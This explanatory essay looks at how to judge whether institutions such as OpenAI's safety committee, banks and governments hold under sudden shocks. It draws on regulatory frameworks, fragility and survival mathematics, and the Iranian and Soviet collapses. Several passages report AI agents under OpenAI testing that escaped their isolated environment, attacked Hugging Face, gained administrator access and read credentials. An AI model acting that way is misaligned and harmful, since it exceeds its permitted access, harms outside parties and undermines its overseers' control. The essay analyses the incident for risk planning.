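# Judging whether an organisation that looks stable will hold under a sudden shock, for AI risk planning

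## The question a planner has to answer

Assessing institutional stability means estimating whether an organisation will keep doing a particular job when its circumstances change suddenly. Bank regulators and analysts who follow foreign governments make such estimates. People who plan for the risks of advanced AI need them too, because their plans rely on organisations to do particular jobs, such as a laboratory withholding a dangerous model, a ministry enforcing a licence, or a cloud company cutting off a customer. The plan fails if the ministry stops working in the one week when the planner relies on it, even if the planner's views on AI were sound.

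A plan might rely on a laboratory's board to stop a dangerous release. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed something close to this for the whole industry at the end of November 2026. Developers would pass each new capability threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Inside OpenAI, the job of refusing would fall largely to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. It has the formal power to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware's attorney general secured that commitment when she let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review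 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

OpenAI has existed since 2015 and may well exist in ten years, but a planner who is told that it is stable still does not know whether the committee would hear of a danger in time, whether it could judge the evidence, or whether anyone would obey it. The public evidence on these points is thin and mixed. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, reported this testimony and also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff for the work. Nine of the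 foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical campaign. Outsiders do not know when the two delays happened or why. The delays are decent evidence that management sometimes accepts the committee's requests, but weak evidence of whether it would accept one it wanted to refuse.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra does not show whether the committee would overrule the company, because CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) presented it as the company's own choice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the committee "may" oversee the company's safety determinations, so it is unclear how many of them reach the committee.

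### What has to go on working

*Institution* here means any lasting organisation that a plan relies on, such as a laboratory, government, bank or firm. Its *function* is the particular job the planner needs it to keep doing. Financial regulators separated the two after the crisis of 2007–09. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates these regulators, published *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*. It defined a bank's critical functions as services to outsiders, such as payments, whose sudden failure would materially harm those outsiders, spread to others or undermine confidence. It listed separately the shared services, such as information technology, that the bank needs to perform those functions.

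A planner can make the same two lists for the committee. The function is halting a release. It depends on the evaluators who test the model, the people who carry the results to the committee, and the engineers who can close access. An example from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, shows why each of them matters. If a trade needs clearance from the risk department, the PRA's *Operational resilience* treats that clearance as part of the trading service, because the bank cannot execute the trade without it.

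A *shock* is a large change in an institution's circumstances that comes faster than its ordinary procedures can respond. A *trigger* is the event that starts a collapse, and it may be small. In a speech as Federal Reserve chairman, Ben Bernanke distinguished triggers from vulnerabilities, which are existing weaknesses (Federal Reserve, 2013). Losses on subprime mortgages were a prominent trigger of the 2007–09 financial crisis. The distinction helps a planner because triggers are hard to foresee, but a vulnerability may already be visible, such as an organisation chart showing that only one manager can authorise a shutdown.

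To *hold* is to go on performing the named function through the shock and for a stated time after it. At least four things can happen to an institution under shock:

- The function continues: the chief executive resigns on Monday, and on Thursday the committee still halts a release.
- The organisation survives but the function is lost: the laboratory goes on selling its products after its evaluators have left, and nobody can tell the committee which models are dangerous.
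- Control passes to someone else: a government takes charge of the laboratory, and its officials decide what to release.
- The organisation ends: the laboratory goes bankrupt, and its creditors sell the models.

People who call an institution stable usually mean that it will survive, perhaps because survival is easier to see from outside than whether the institution still performs the function the planner needs. That function can continue even when the institution fails or loses control. Officials who take over a laboratory might block releases more firmly than its board did, and the FSB wants a failed bank's important functions to continue while the authorities deal with the bank itself. An institution can also fail the planner by continuing to operate. The PRA accepts that a firm can sometimes do more harm by continuing a service than by suspending it, for instance when it cannot vouch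 for its data. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps every product running through a crisis has failed if the planner was counting on it to stop.

### Robust, resilient, fragile

An institution is robust if a shock changes little in it, and resilient if it recovers after damage. The PRA (2021) uses "resilient" for both, saying that firms should prevent disruption where they can, keep services going during an incident, return to normal promptly and learn from what happened. For AI planning it is better to keep the two apart, because a committee that loses its members and reconvenes a month later has recovered, but too late to stop a release planned for the week it lost them.

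Fragility is a response to stress in which harm grows faster than the stress does. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, give the idea an exact form. Write Π(z) for the harm from a stress of strength z, counted as a negative number. A thing is fragile if

Π(nz) < n · Π(z), for every n greater than 1 and every stress nz below the breaking point.

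One shock of strength nz does more damage than n shocks of strength z. A coffee cup survives years of small knocks but breaks in one fall. Taleb and Douady argue that anything breakable that has lasted must respond this way, because small stresses vastly outnumber large ones. The earth has close to 8,000 micro-earthquakes a day. If damage rose only in proportion to strength, the combined effect of those tremors would already have destroyed the buildings.

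An institution's age is some evidence that it will last, but most of those years contained only small shocks, which a fragile institution could also have survived. A more direct test is to double the stress and compare the harm. If losing ten evaluators delays a safety review by three days and losing twenty delays it by fifteen, the review process is fragile. Rules with a cut-off are an extreme case. A committee of four that needs three members for a vote works normally with one absent but cannot act with two absent. Taleb and Douady point out that systems built to withstand stress up to a fixed level are especially sensitive to mistakes about how large the stress might be.

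### Why speed matters apart from size

Two shocks of the same size can have different results if one arrives faster. In an invented example, a laboratory has 100 safety posts, hiring fills a quarter of the vacant posts each month, and safety reviews stop once 20 posts are vacant. If four people leave each month, vacancies level off at 16, because hiring then replaces four people a month, and the reviews continue indefinitely. By the time 30 people have left at this rate, about 14 posts are vacant. If the same 30 people leave in a single week, nearly 30 posts are vacant and the reviews stop. Steady departures eventually stop the reviews only if more than five people leave each month. At six a month, vacancies rise towards 24 and the reviews stop after about seven months.

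Mathematicians study this kind of failure as rate-induced tipping, in which a system fails because conditions change too fast. In the more familiar kind of tipping, a system collapses once an outside pressure passes a critical level, however slowly it rises. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, analyse systems that have a critical rate but may have no critical level. The system's stable state moves as conditions change, and the system follows it if the change is slow enough. Above the critical rate, the system falls behind and ends up in a different state, even though the stable state never disappears. Certain nerve cells, for example, adapt to a voltage that rises slowly, even to a very high level, and fire only when it rises fast. Wieczorek and colleagues also distinguish irreversible tipping from reversible tipping, in which the system moves far from its stable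 state and then returns. A planner should count reversible tipping as a failure too if the system's function was needed before it returned.

Applying this to a board or a ministry is an analogy. Nobody has measured the critical rate of a safety committee, and there may be no single figure. Even in ecology, where the idea has more data behind it, researchers sometimes use a spread of tipping probabilities instead of one threshold, as *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains. The planner can still take from the mathematics the idea of comparing two speeds.

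An institution can prevent the harm from a shock only if its decision time is shorter than the damage time. Damage time runs from the start of the shock until the harm is done. Decision time is the total time the institution needs to notice the shock, report it, convene, decide and carry out the decision. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted a weekend and involved over 17,000 separate actions. According to Not For Private Gain, a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and it did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. With that delay, even a committee able to vote within an hour would have voted too late to prevent the harm.

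How long the company had to respond depends heavily on when the count starts, though. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May without grasping what it meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it need not be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. If the count starts in June, the company had about two weeks, enough time for even a part-time committee to meet. Whether anyone told the committee is not public. The attack was fast, but the weakness that allowed it was weeks old, so a shorter reporting line to the committee might have helped more than a faster vote.

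### The shocks on the list

AI planners mostly worry about six sudden shocks, and they strike different links in the chain.

A government order can take the decision away from the laboratory. Mild versions already occur. The *OpenAI Report Card* recounts that on 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for documents on their safety incidents. Lawyers have time to answer a demand for documents, but an order to hand over a model by midnight would test a laboratory differently because they would have much less time to respond.

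In a security breach, the institution may lose the tools it would use to respond. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, so responders had reason to doubt their own network. If many staff leave at once, the institution loses the people who know how to run the tests and carry out orders. OpenAI came close to this in November 2023, when most of its employees threatened to leave during its board crisis.

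Losing chips or cloud supply can stop safety work as well as the product if both run on the same rented computers. The PRA accepts that cloud outsourcing can make a firm more resilient while creating new risks, and it expects firms to stay within their limits whether or not a supplier is involved. If funding stops, the organisation can miss payroll and lose much of its staff within weeks. In both cases, as the FSB points out, it is easier to find another provider when one firm fails alone than when the whole market is in trouble. An outside evaluator could step in if one laboratory were hit, but a chip embargo would affect the evaluator too.

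The remaining shock, an abrupt jump in capability, is unusual because the institution stays intact while its procedures stop fitting the models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now serves on the committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that full automation of AI research could set off a very rapid acceleration, and that it might be several months or several years away. A smaller mismatch has already appeared. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for the "critical" level to its rules for judging dangerous models before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the company rated an earlier Astra model "critical" for cyberattack capability before it had updated the rules.

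### A question that can be scored

The PRA already has banks answer a testable question. A bank names an important service with an identifiable user, then sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to that service it can accept. The tolerance must always include a length of time. To find it, staff may imagine an outage, judge the harm, and lengthen the outage until the harm becomes unacceptable, which happens after five days in the PRA's example. They assume the disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. The tolerance must also apply at peak times, which for an AI laboratory might mean the week of a rival's launch.

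The PRA uses this to set a standard that firms must meet. A planner wants the *conditional failure probability*, which is the chance that the institution fails to hold if a named shock occurs. The planner estimates the chance of the shock separately. The planner's question therefore has to specify a function, a shock, a time limit and a rule for deciding whether the institution held.

"Will OpenAI's governance remain stable through 2027?" has only a date. After a calm year one reader would answer yes because the committee still exists, another would answer no because a director resigned, and neither would have learned anything about a crisis. A better version reads:

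> Suppose at least a quarter of OpenAI's research staff leave within 14 days during 2027. Within the next 60 days, an outside auditor runs a drill and warns the Safety and Security Committee in writing that a model due for release has crossed a threshold at which the company's rules forbid release. Will the committee order a halt within 72 hours, and will engineers close access to a test copy of the model within a further 24 hours?

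The answer is yes if the auditor logs both steps as completed in time. It is no if the committee has too few members to vote, misses the deadline or decides against a halt, or if the engineers do not act. If too few people leave, or no drill takes place, nobody scores the question. The 96-hour limit comes from the damage time, since the planner here assumes that the company releases a model five days after its final tests.

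The drill is included because a mass departure and a truly dangerous model may never coincide, and if they did, the evidence would probably stay inside the company. But a drill costs the company no revenue, so it tests whether the committee can act quickly and gives little evidence of whether management would give way. Testing that requires a companion question about a real halt to which the chief executive objects. The rule for answering it has to take account of who stopped the release. Under a looser rule, such as "the model did not come out", GPT-6.1 Astra would count as a success for a committee even though nobody had defied it.

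## What a long record of survival shows

A planner who asks whether an institution would survive a particular shock will seldom find that it has already faced that shock. The institution's age is much easier to find. OpenAI, for example, is about 11 years old, and some banks are more than 200. How useful age is as evidence of stability depends on whether the risk of failure falls as institutions grow older, and on how many of those years included a shock.

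The *hazard rate* is the chance that an institution which has survived until now will fail in the next year. It is easy to confuse with the share of institutions that fail at a given age. Few people die at 105, because few live that long, but anyone who reaches 105 has a high hazard rate. If the rate stays at h every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 7% a year, about half of any group fails within ten years and about half of the remainder fails in the next ten, so the group's half-life is about ten years.

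### Counting failures in a comparison group

To get a base rate, a planner divides the number of failures in a set of comparable institutions by their combined years of observation. If 30 research institutes are observed for a combined 250 years and five close, the base rate is 5/250, or 2% a year. At that rate, even a good warning sign would mostly produce false alarms.

The sum should also include institutes that are still open, each with the years it has lasted so far. Leaving them out makes the whole group look shorter-lived than it is. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 (*The mortality of companies*, 2015). When they counted only companies that had both appeared and vanished within the period, the half-life was about 7 years. When they included companies still trading, it rose to between 10.5 and 12 years,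 depending on the method. Dividing deaths by total years lived, as in the institutes example, gave a hazard rate of 5.8% a year.

The planner also has to check what the researchers counted as a failure. Daepp and colleagues treated a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Bankruptcy and liquidation together therefore ended only about 0.5% of companies a year, though the true rate may be higher because over a quarter of the deaths are listed only as "other". Using the overall death rate of 5.8% a year as the chance that a laboratory goes bankrupt could overstate the risk by a factor of ten. The 5.8% rate is more relevant if the planner fears that a new owner would drop the function.

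Political scientists face the same choice. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime ends when those rules change, even if the country remains a dictatorship. By this definition, the median regime lasted 14 years. Studies that use a common index of democracy count a dictatorship as ending only when the country becomes democratic, which gives a median of 28 years. They do not count Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda as an ending, because one autocrat replaced another. But a foreign ministry that relied on a promise from the previous president, Milton Obote, would have counted the coup as a failure of the regime.

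The choice of comparison group matters as much. Geddes and colleagues separate military regimes, in which officers rule and restrain one another, from personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments. Together, these two types last a median of only 8 years. Monarchies and dominant-party regimes last much longer. The yearly failure rate is about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies, although the figure for monarchies comes from only 19 cases. A planner who classed a monarchy as a military regime would overstate its yearly risk of failure more than sixfold.

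All these rates describe an average year, but the planner needs the chance of failure after a shock. One such figure comes from Geddes and colleagues, who report that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime. In the other cases the regime survived, as in Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak, a member of President Anwar Sadat's inner circle, replaced him after his assassination. Personalist regimes are less likely to survive the loss of a leader, and their leaders and regimes fall at similar rates, which is a reason to ask how much a laboratory depends on its founder. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because it includes orderly successions as well as violent ones, and some leaders fell because their regimes were already collapsing.

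If nothing in the comparison group has failed yet, the division gives a risk of zero, which is not believable. For this case, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2). Applied to the two delays in Kolter's testimony, Laplace's rule would still put the chance that OpenAI resists a third request at one in four, because two successes are little evidence. The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start, so it is too pessimistic where there were already good reasons for trust.

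### Whether the risk falls with age

Researchers disagree about how a firm's risk of failure changes with age, and Daepp and colleagues review the main theories. New firms may be the most vulnerable because they lack skills and connections, or the risk may peak a little later, once a firm has spent its starting money. Firms may also become more vulnerable as they age, either because they accumulate rules and stale relationships or because they have adapted so closely to past conditions that a new kind of shock hits them harder.

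In Daepp and colleagues' data, the hazard rate was roughly constant, meaning that a listed company's chance of disappearing in the next year hardly depended on how long it had been listed. The half-life was about a decade in every business sector. This is fairly strong evidence against treating age as protection, but the study measures age from when a company first reports sales in the database, so a firm founded a century before it joined the stock market counts as new. Slightly fewer companies disappeared in their first years in the database than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because selling shares had just given them cash.

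The constant rate also seems not to hold for very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if companies everywhere died at about 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, so at least a few must face a much lower risk than the rest.

Age is more clearly linked to failure among young businesses. Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years*, examined American business establishments from 1977 to 2016 and found that the failure rate mostly fell over the first five years. The two findings are compatible, because many weak businesses close long before they could sell shares to the public. But age may not be the cause. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) presents a model in which every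 firm faces the same constant risk of sudden exit and also closes if it shrinks below a minimum viable size. The failure rate still falls with age, because the survivors have mostly grown further above that minimum. In that model, a large young firm is safer than a small old one. Daepp and colleagues likewise found that companies that were larger when they entered the data lived longer. For an AI laboratory, size and cash may be more informative than the founding date.

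Geddes and colleagues report how long regimes of each type last but do not test whether a regime of a given type becomes less likely to fail as it ages. Their yearly rates can still show how a mixed group can seem to become safer when none of its members do. If 100 military regimes fail at a constant 13% a year and 100 monarchies at a constant 2%, the whole group at first fails at 7.5% a year. After 20 years about six of the military regimes and 67 of the monarchies remain, and the group fails at about 3% a year because most of the surviving regimes are monarchies.

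### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the idea that old things tend to outlast new ones. It is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians were said to discuss how long careers last. In its narrow form, a thing's expected remaining life equals its age. Taleb's example is a book that has been in print for forty years and can be expected to stay in print for another forty. In its broad form, the idea is only that expected remaining life increases with age.

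Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out when the broad form is true. It holds if the hazard rate falls over time. If the rate is constant and known, it does not hold. A radioactive atom that has lasted an hour is no likelier to last the next hour than a fresh one. But if the rate is constant and *unknown*, the effect returns, because each year of survival makes the higher rates less credible. Suppose the rate k could be anything from 0 to K, with every value equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of surviving t years is

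S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which is close to 1/(Kt) once t is large. The estimated hazard rate is then about 1/t, or 5% a year at the age of 20 and 2.5% at 40. The institution itself may be exactly as it was on its first day. As Ord puts it, the change is in the observer. He shows that the effect can appear even when the true risk rises with age, provided that it does not rise too steeply.

This makes the Lindy effect much less reassuring for a planner. An institution's long survival justifies a lower estimate of its risk, but gives no reason to think that surviving has strengthened it. Long survival also adds little when better information is available. People know so much about human lifespans that learning that one person has reached 80 barely changes the estimates, and because human risk rises exponentially in later life, an 80-year-old can expect fewer further years than a child.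 The effect also fades if the risk cannot fall below some minimum. If a laboratory always has at least a 1% yearly chance of losing its licence, the estimate should never fall below 1%, however old the laboratory gets.

### Gott's random visitor

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the date of his visit. There was therefore a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. So he gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting from two years and eight months to 24 years more, and it came down 20 years later.

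Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, turned this into a general rule. With 95% confidence, something's remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. He claimed that past duration roughly measures robustness against future calamities as well as those already survived, which would be useful to AI planners if true. Under his rule, the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), so OpenAI, at 11 years old, would have about an 8% chance of ending within a year.

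The physicist Caves (2000) showed in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's reasoning works only for a visitor who does not know how old the Wall is. Once he learns that it is eight years old, assuming that he arrived at a random moment in its history no longer helps him. He should instead start with what he already believed about how long such walls last, rule out every duration under eight years, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. His forecast then depends on what he knows about walls and governments.

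Caves gives examples in which Gott's rule is plainly wrong. The rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. A prisoner who knows that a 30-minute timer has run for 20 minutes has ten minutes left, but the rule gives him a two in three chance of at least ten more. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six elderly dogs that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour.

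Ord credits Gott with using the rule to make good predictions about Broadway plays and the reigns of world leaders. Caves replies that the ranges are so wide that they are hard to miss. The New York Times reported that Gott applied the same reasoning to the Soviet Union after a visit in 1977, when the state was about 55 years old. At that age, the 95% rule gives a range of 17 months to more than 2,100 further years. The 50% rule gives 18 to 165 years, but the Soviet Union lasted only another 14.

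Gott's rule makes sense only when nothing is known about how quickly things of that kind usually end. But institutions have characteristic time spans. Caves points out that their loyalties and management change over a generation of about 30 years. He also thinks that current facts about an institution, such as a government's popularity or a magazine's accounts, are "far more cogent" than its age combined with general figures on longevity. Gott's rule uses only age, so its 8% for OpenAI would be the same whether or not the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

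### Two institutions with the same twenty years

Both the Lindy argument and Gott's mistakenly treat every year of survival alike. Suppose, for example, that shocks come in 4% of years. A robust institution fails in 5% of shocks and a fragile one in 50%, and neither fails otherwise. The yearly risk of failure is then 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%, for the robust institution and 0.04 × 0.50, or 2%, for the fragile one.

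A planner knows that an institution has survived for 20 years, but not whether it is robust or fragile. A robust institution survives that long with probability 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.961, and a fragile one with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668, so the robust one is only 1.44 times as likely to do so. If she first thought the two types equally likely, the record should raise her probability that the institution is robust from 50% to 59%.

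There is a 44% chance that a 20-year period contains no shock, so surviving 20 years is weaker evidence that an institution is robust than surviving one known shock. A robust institution survives a shock with probability 0.95, and a fragile one with probability 0.50. Someone who knows that the 20 years were free of shocks learns nothing from them about robustness, because both kinds of institution were certain to survive.

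| What the planner knows | Probability if robust | Probability if fragile | Odds in favour of robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived 20 years, shocks in 4% of years | 0.961 | 0.668 | 1.44 to 1 |
| Survived one known shock | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Survived 20 years known to contain no shock | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Survived 20 years, shocks in 30% of years | 0.739 | 0.039 | 19 to 1 |

At the 4% rate, an institution would have to survive for about 127 years before its record favoured robustness by 10 to 1. Surviving four known shocks would be enough to exceed that ratio. Taleb and the security analyst Gregory Treverton also look for survived shocks when they judge whether a country is stable.

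If the shock rate rises to 30% a year, the fragile institution's yearly risk of failure goes from 2% to 15%, and the robust one's from 0.2% to 1.5%. Over five years, the fragile institution's chance of failing rises from about 10% to 56%. Both institutions respond to each shock as before, but they face more shocks. A failure rate taken from the calm period would be too low by a factor of 7.5 for either kind, and the calm record would have given the planner very little help in telling them apart. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring more frequent shocks therefore cannot apply the failure rate of laboratories or ministries in quieter decades to the years ahead.

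The conditional failure probability avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on how often shocks come. Before looking at the record, the planner who thought both kinds equally likely would expect the institution to fail in 27.5% of shocks. Twenty years of survival at the 4% shock rate would lower her estimate by about four percentage points, to 23%.

### Old institutions and old shocks

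An institution's great age deserves weight when it reflects many shocks survived. A 200-year-old bank, for example, has probably come through wars, panics and changes of government. Even with shocks in only 4% of years, surviving two centuries favours robustness by about 38 to 1, and the table shows that 20 years in a turbulent period count for far more than 20 in a calm one. But if the planner can find out which shocks the institution met, she can count them directly instead of inferring them from its age.

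The new shock must also resemble the earlier ones for the record to be useful. If an institution has survived four financial shocks, the planner who began with even odds should now put its chance of failing in a fifth of the same kind at about 8%. If the new shock tests an unrelated weakness, such as dependence on one supplier of chips, the four successes are no evidence about it and her estimate stays at 27.5%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the new shock tests the same weakness as the old ones, her estimate should be about 18%. Most disagreement over an old institution is likely to be about whether the new shock resembles the old ones, which the length of its record cannot settle.

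A long history of adaptation might even make an institution more vulnerable to an unfamiliar shock, if it has become specialised in surviving the ones it knows. Daepp and colleagues mention Kongo Gumi, reputedly the world's oldest company, which was founded in AD 578 and survived for more than 1,400 years but still went into liquidation in 2006.

The institution may have changed as well. If its managers and their loyalties turn over within a generation, as Caves suggests, a shock it survived 60 years ago tested different people from those there now. Before counting a past shock as evidence, the planner should find out when it happened, what it damaged, who was in charge and whether the function she needs kept running. If a laboratory's staff stayed through a boardroom crisis, that is some evidence of how loyal they would be in a similar crisis, but almost none about whether its safety reviews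 would continue if its cloud supplier cut it off.

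## Governments that fell within weeks, and governments that held

If an institution has never faced the shock a planner is worried about, the planner can look at how others fared under a similar one. Governments are well documented, but the examples that come to mind first are usually the ones that fell, such as the Shah's in Iran, the Soviet Union's, Bashar al-Assad's in Syria, and East Germany's in 1989. The economist Timur Kuran explained East Germany's sudden collapse by people's habit of hiding their real opinions. Most of these governments had an unpopular leader and a struggling economy, but that doesn't establish those two features as warning signs, because governments that held may have had them too.

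A list of governments that collapsed cannot show whether the features they shared are warning signs, because it leaves out the governments that had the same features and survived. Suppose 20 governments fell after a severe shock, 16 of them in recession, and another 180 survived a similar shock, 144 of them in recession. Then 16 of the 160 governments in recession fell, as did 4 of the 40 others. Both rates are 10%, so recession would not help predict which governments fall. If only 36 of the survivors had been in recession, the list of collapses would be the same, but the rates would be 31% and 3%, and recession would be an excellent warning sign.

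Such a list also makes forecasters look worse than they are, because it includes the confident predictions of stability that failed but none that came true. In *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (1979), an internal CIA inquiry into why the agency's analysts misread the Shah's fall, Robert Jervis and a colleague concede that the dominant view is usually right, or at least closer to the truth than many of the alternatives. Analysts also wrongly predict collapse. Mina (2026) points out in *Survival Is Not Strength* that for decades they have read one crisis after another as a sign that Iran's Islamic Republic was nearly exhausted, and it has outlasted all those forecasts.

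The sample is small and lopsided, with three governments that fell and one that has held so far, but even a single exception can rule out some explanations.

### Iran, 1978 to 1979

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had oil money, a large army and the backing of the United States. American officials relied on him for, among other things, hosting the listening posts in northern Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests (Lim, *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*). Two years before he fled, the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s". It also described him as in fine health, but *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019) notes that he had the cancer that killed him in 1980.

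In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". Lim traces the sentence to a congressional staff report, and Balzer's *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* (2019) identifies the original study as "Iran after the Shah". A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah would probably remain actively in power for another ten years. The American agencies were also drafting a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement on a subject. The CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran* (1984) gives the title of the 23 August draft as "Iran: Continuity Through 1985".

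By then the unrest was seven months old. On 7 January a Tehran newspaper had called the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini a foreign agent, and seminary students had rioted in the religious city of Qom. Demonstrations spread, and merchants closed bazaars that had stayed open for more than a decade. Strikes reached the oilfields in late September, and by the end of October output had fallen to a quarter of normal. The Shah appointed a military government on 6 November and left the country in mid-January 1979. On 11 February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and Khomeini's followers took power. This was 13 months after the first riots, but only about three months after the Shah appointed the military government.

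According to the CIA's inquiry, analysts relied on two beliefs, that the opposition would split and that the Shah would use force if matters became serious. Almost nothing could have disproved either belief before the disaster, because a united opposition could still split later and a ruler who had held back could still order a crackdown. Analysts even took the Shah's restraint as a sign that the situation was not serious. The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile, because a crackdown would probably have united the opposition.

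Nobody at the agency wrote a paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. When officials considered Iran without the Shah, they imagined that he had died of illness or been assassinated, and they assumed that the Crown Prince, the Empress and the army would carry on.

Yet the Shah's past gave a reason to doubt that he would use force. Balzer describes two earlier crises that the Shah had survived. In 1953 he fled the country, and a general, backed by the CIA and the British, recovered the throne for him. In 1963, when Khomeini's followers filled the streets, the prime minister, Asadollah Alam, gave the order to fire. Because other men had made these decisions, the two episodes were rather poor evidence of what the Shah himself would do, but analysts remembered only that the monarchy had put down unrest by force.

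The outcome also depended on how many protesters were willing to risk being shot. If few were, the army could have cleared the streets with moderate force, but if many were, it would have had to kill on a scale that might have broken its own morale. People kept demonstrating after soldiers had killed other demonstrators, which suggested that many were willing, and anyone reading the reports in 1978 could have noticed this. Jervis and his colleague say that analysts rarely raised the question.

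They do not claim that a better team would have foreseen the revolution in the spring, and they doubt that the agency could have recognised the extreme danger much before September. They admit that even in retrospect it is hard to say why the Shah did not crack down. By their account, the CIA concluded in early November that he might fall, although the CIA's 1984 memorandum dates this conclusion to late November. Either way, American officials had at most about three months' warning. Ray Takeyh quotes Stansfield Turner, the agency's director, as later saying that it had failed to forecast that a 78-year-old cleric who had been in exile for 15 years would unite the opposition.

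Balzer puts more of the blame on the White House. He argues that by September the reports were bleak enough to make an open-minded reader question the policy of unconditional support, but nobody senior reconsidered it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, didn't ask the CIA who the Shah's opponents were until late October, according to MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took*. A congressional panel also blamed policymakers and quoted an analyst who complained that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran", according to a January 1979 United Press International article reprinted in The Mossadegh Project's *Pointing the Finger* (2015). Balzer thinks that pressing the Shah to share power might have saved the monarchy, but he accepts that nobody can know, because the moderates it would have brought into government were weak.

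### The Soviet Union, 1985 to 1991

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, the Soviet Union matched or exceeded the United States on several measures of military strength. A National Intelligence Estimate that November described a slowing economy and serious social troubles, but concluded that over the next five years "and for the foreseeable future" these troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's control or threaten the economy with collapse.

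Gorbachev's reforms then loosened that control faster than they improved the economy. By 1991 the governments of the 15 republics were passing laws that contradicted Moscow's, and inflation was heading for at least 40%. A treaty that would hand most central powers to the republics was due to be signed on 20 August. On 18 August, hardliners detained Gorbachev. Their coup failed within three days, after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Ukraine voted for independence on 1 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December. The decline had lasted decades, but the state ended only about four months after the coup.

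Turner, who had left the CIA in 1981, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in the autumn of 1991 that the agency had failed to forecast the size of the Soviet crisis. He allowed that some individual analysts might have been prescient, but said the view that reached the president "missed by a mile". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan quoted him for years and in 1995 proposed a bill to abolish the agency. Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, found no case of Moynihan quoting an actual intelligence report.

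Berkowitz and Richelson had already answered the charge in *The CIA Vindicated*, after the government released some of the documents. They rely most on what analysts wrote in the final months. In April 1991 the head of the CIA's Soviet office sent the White House a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron", which raised the possibility of a coup. It cited as evidence that hardliners had spoken publicly of using the army to restore order, that officers who favoured democracy had lost important posts, and that the security forces had shown they could move large numbers of troops into Moscow at short notice. In May the CIA predicted that power would shift to the republics within a year unless a "traditionalist coup" blocked it. Analysts also expected that the plotters would be unable to consolidate control if they struck. On 17 August the president's daily briefing warned that hardliners might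 act soon, and they did so the next day.

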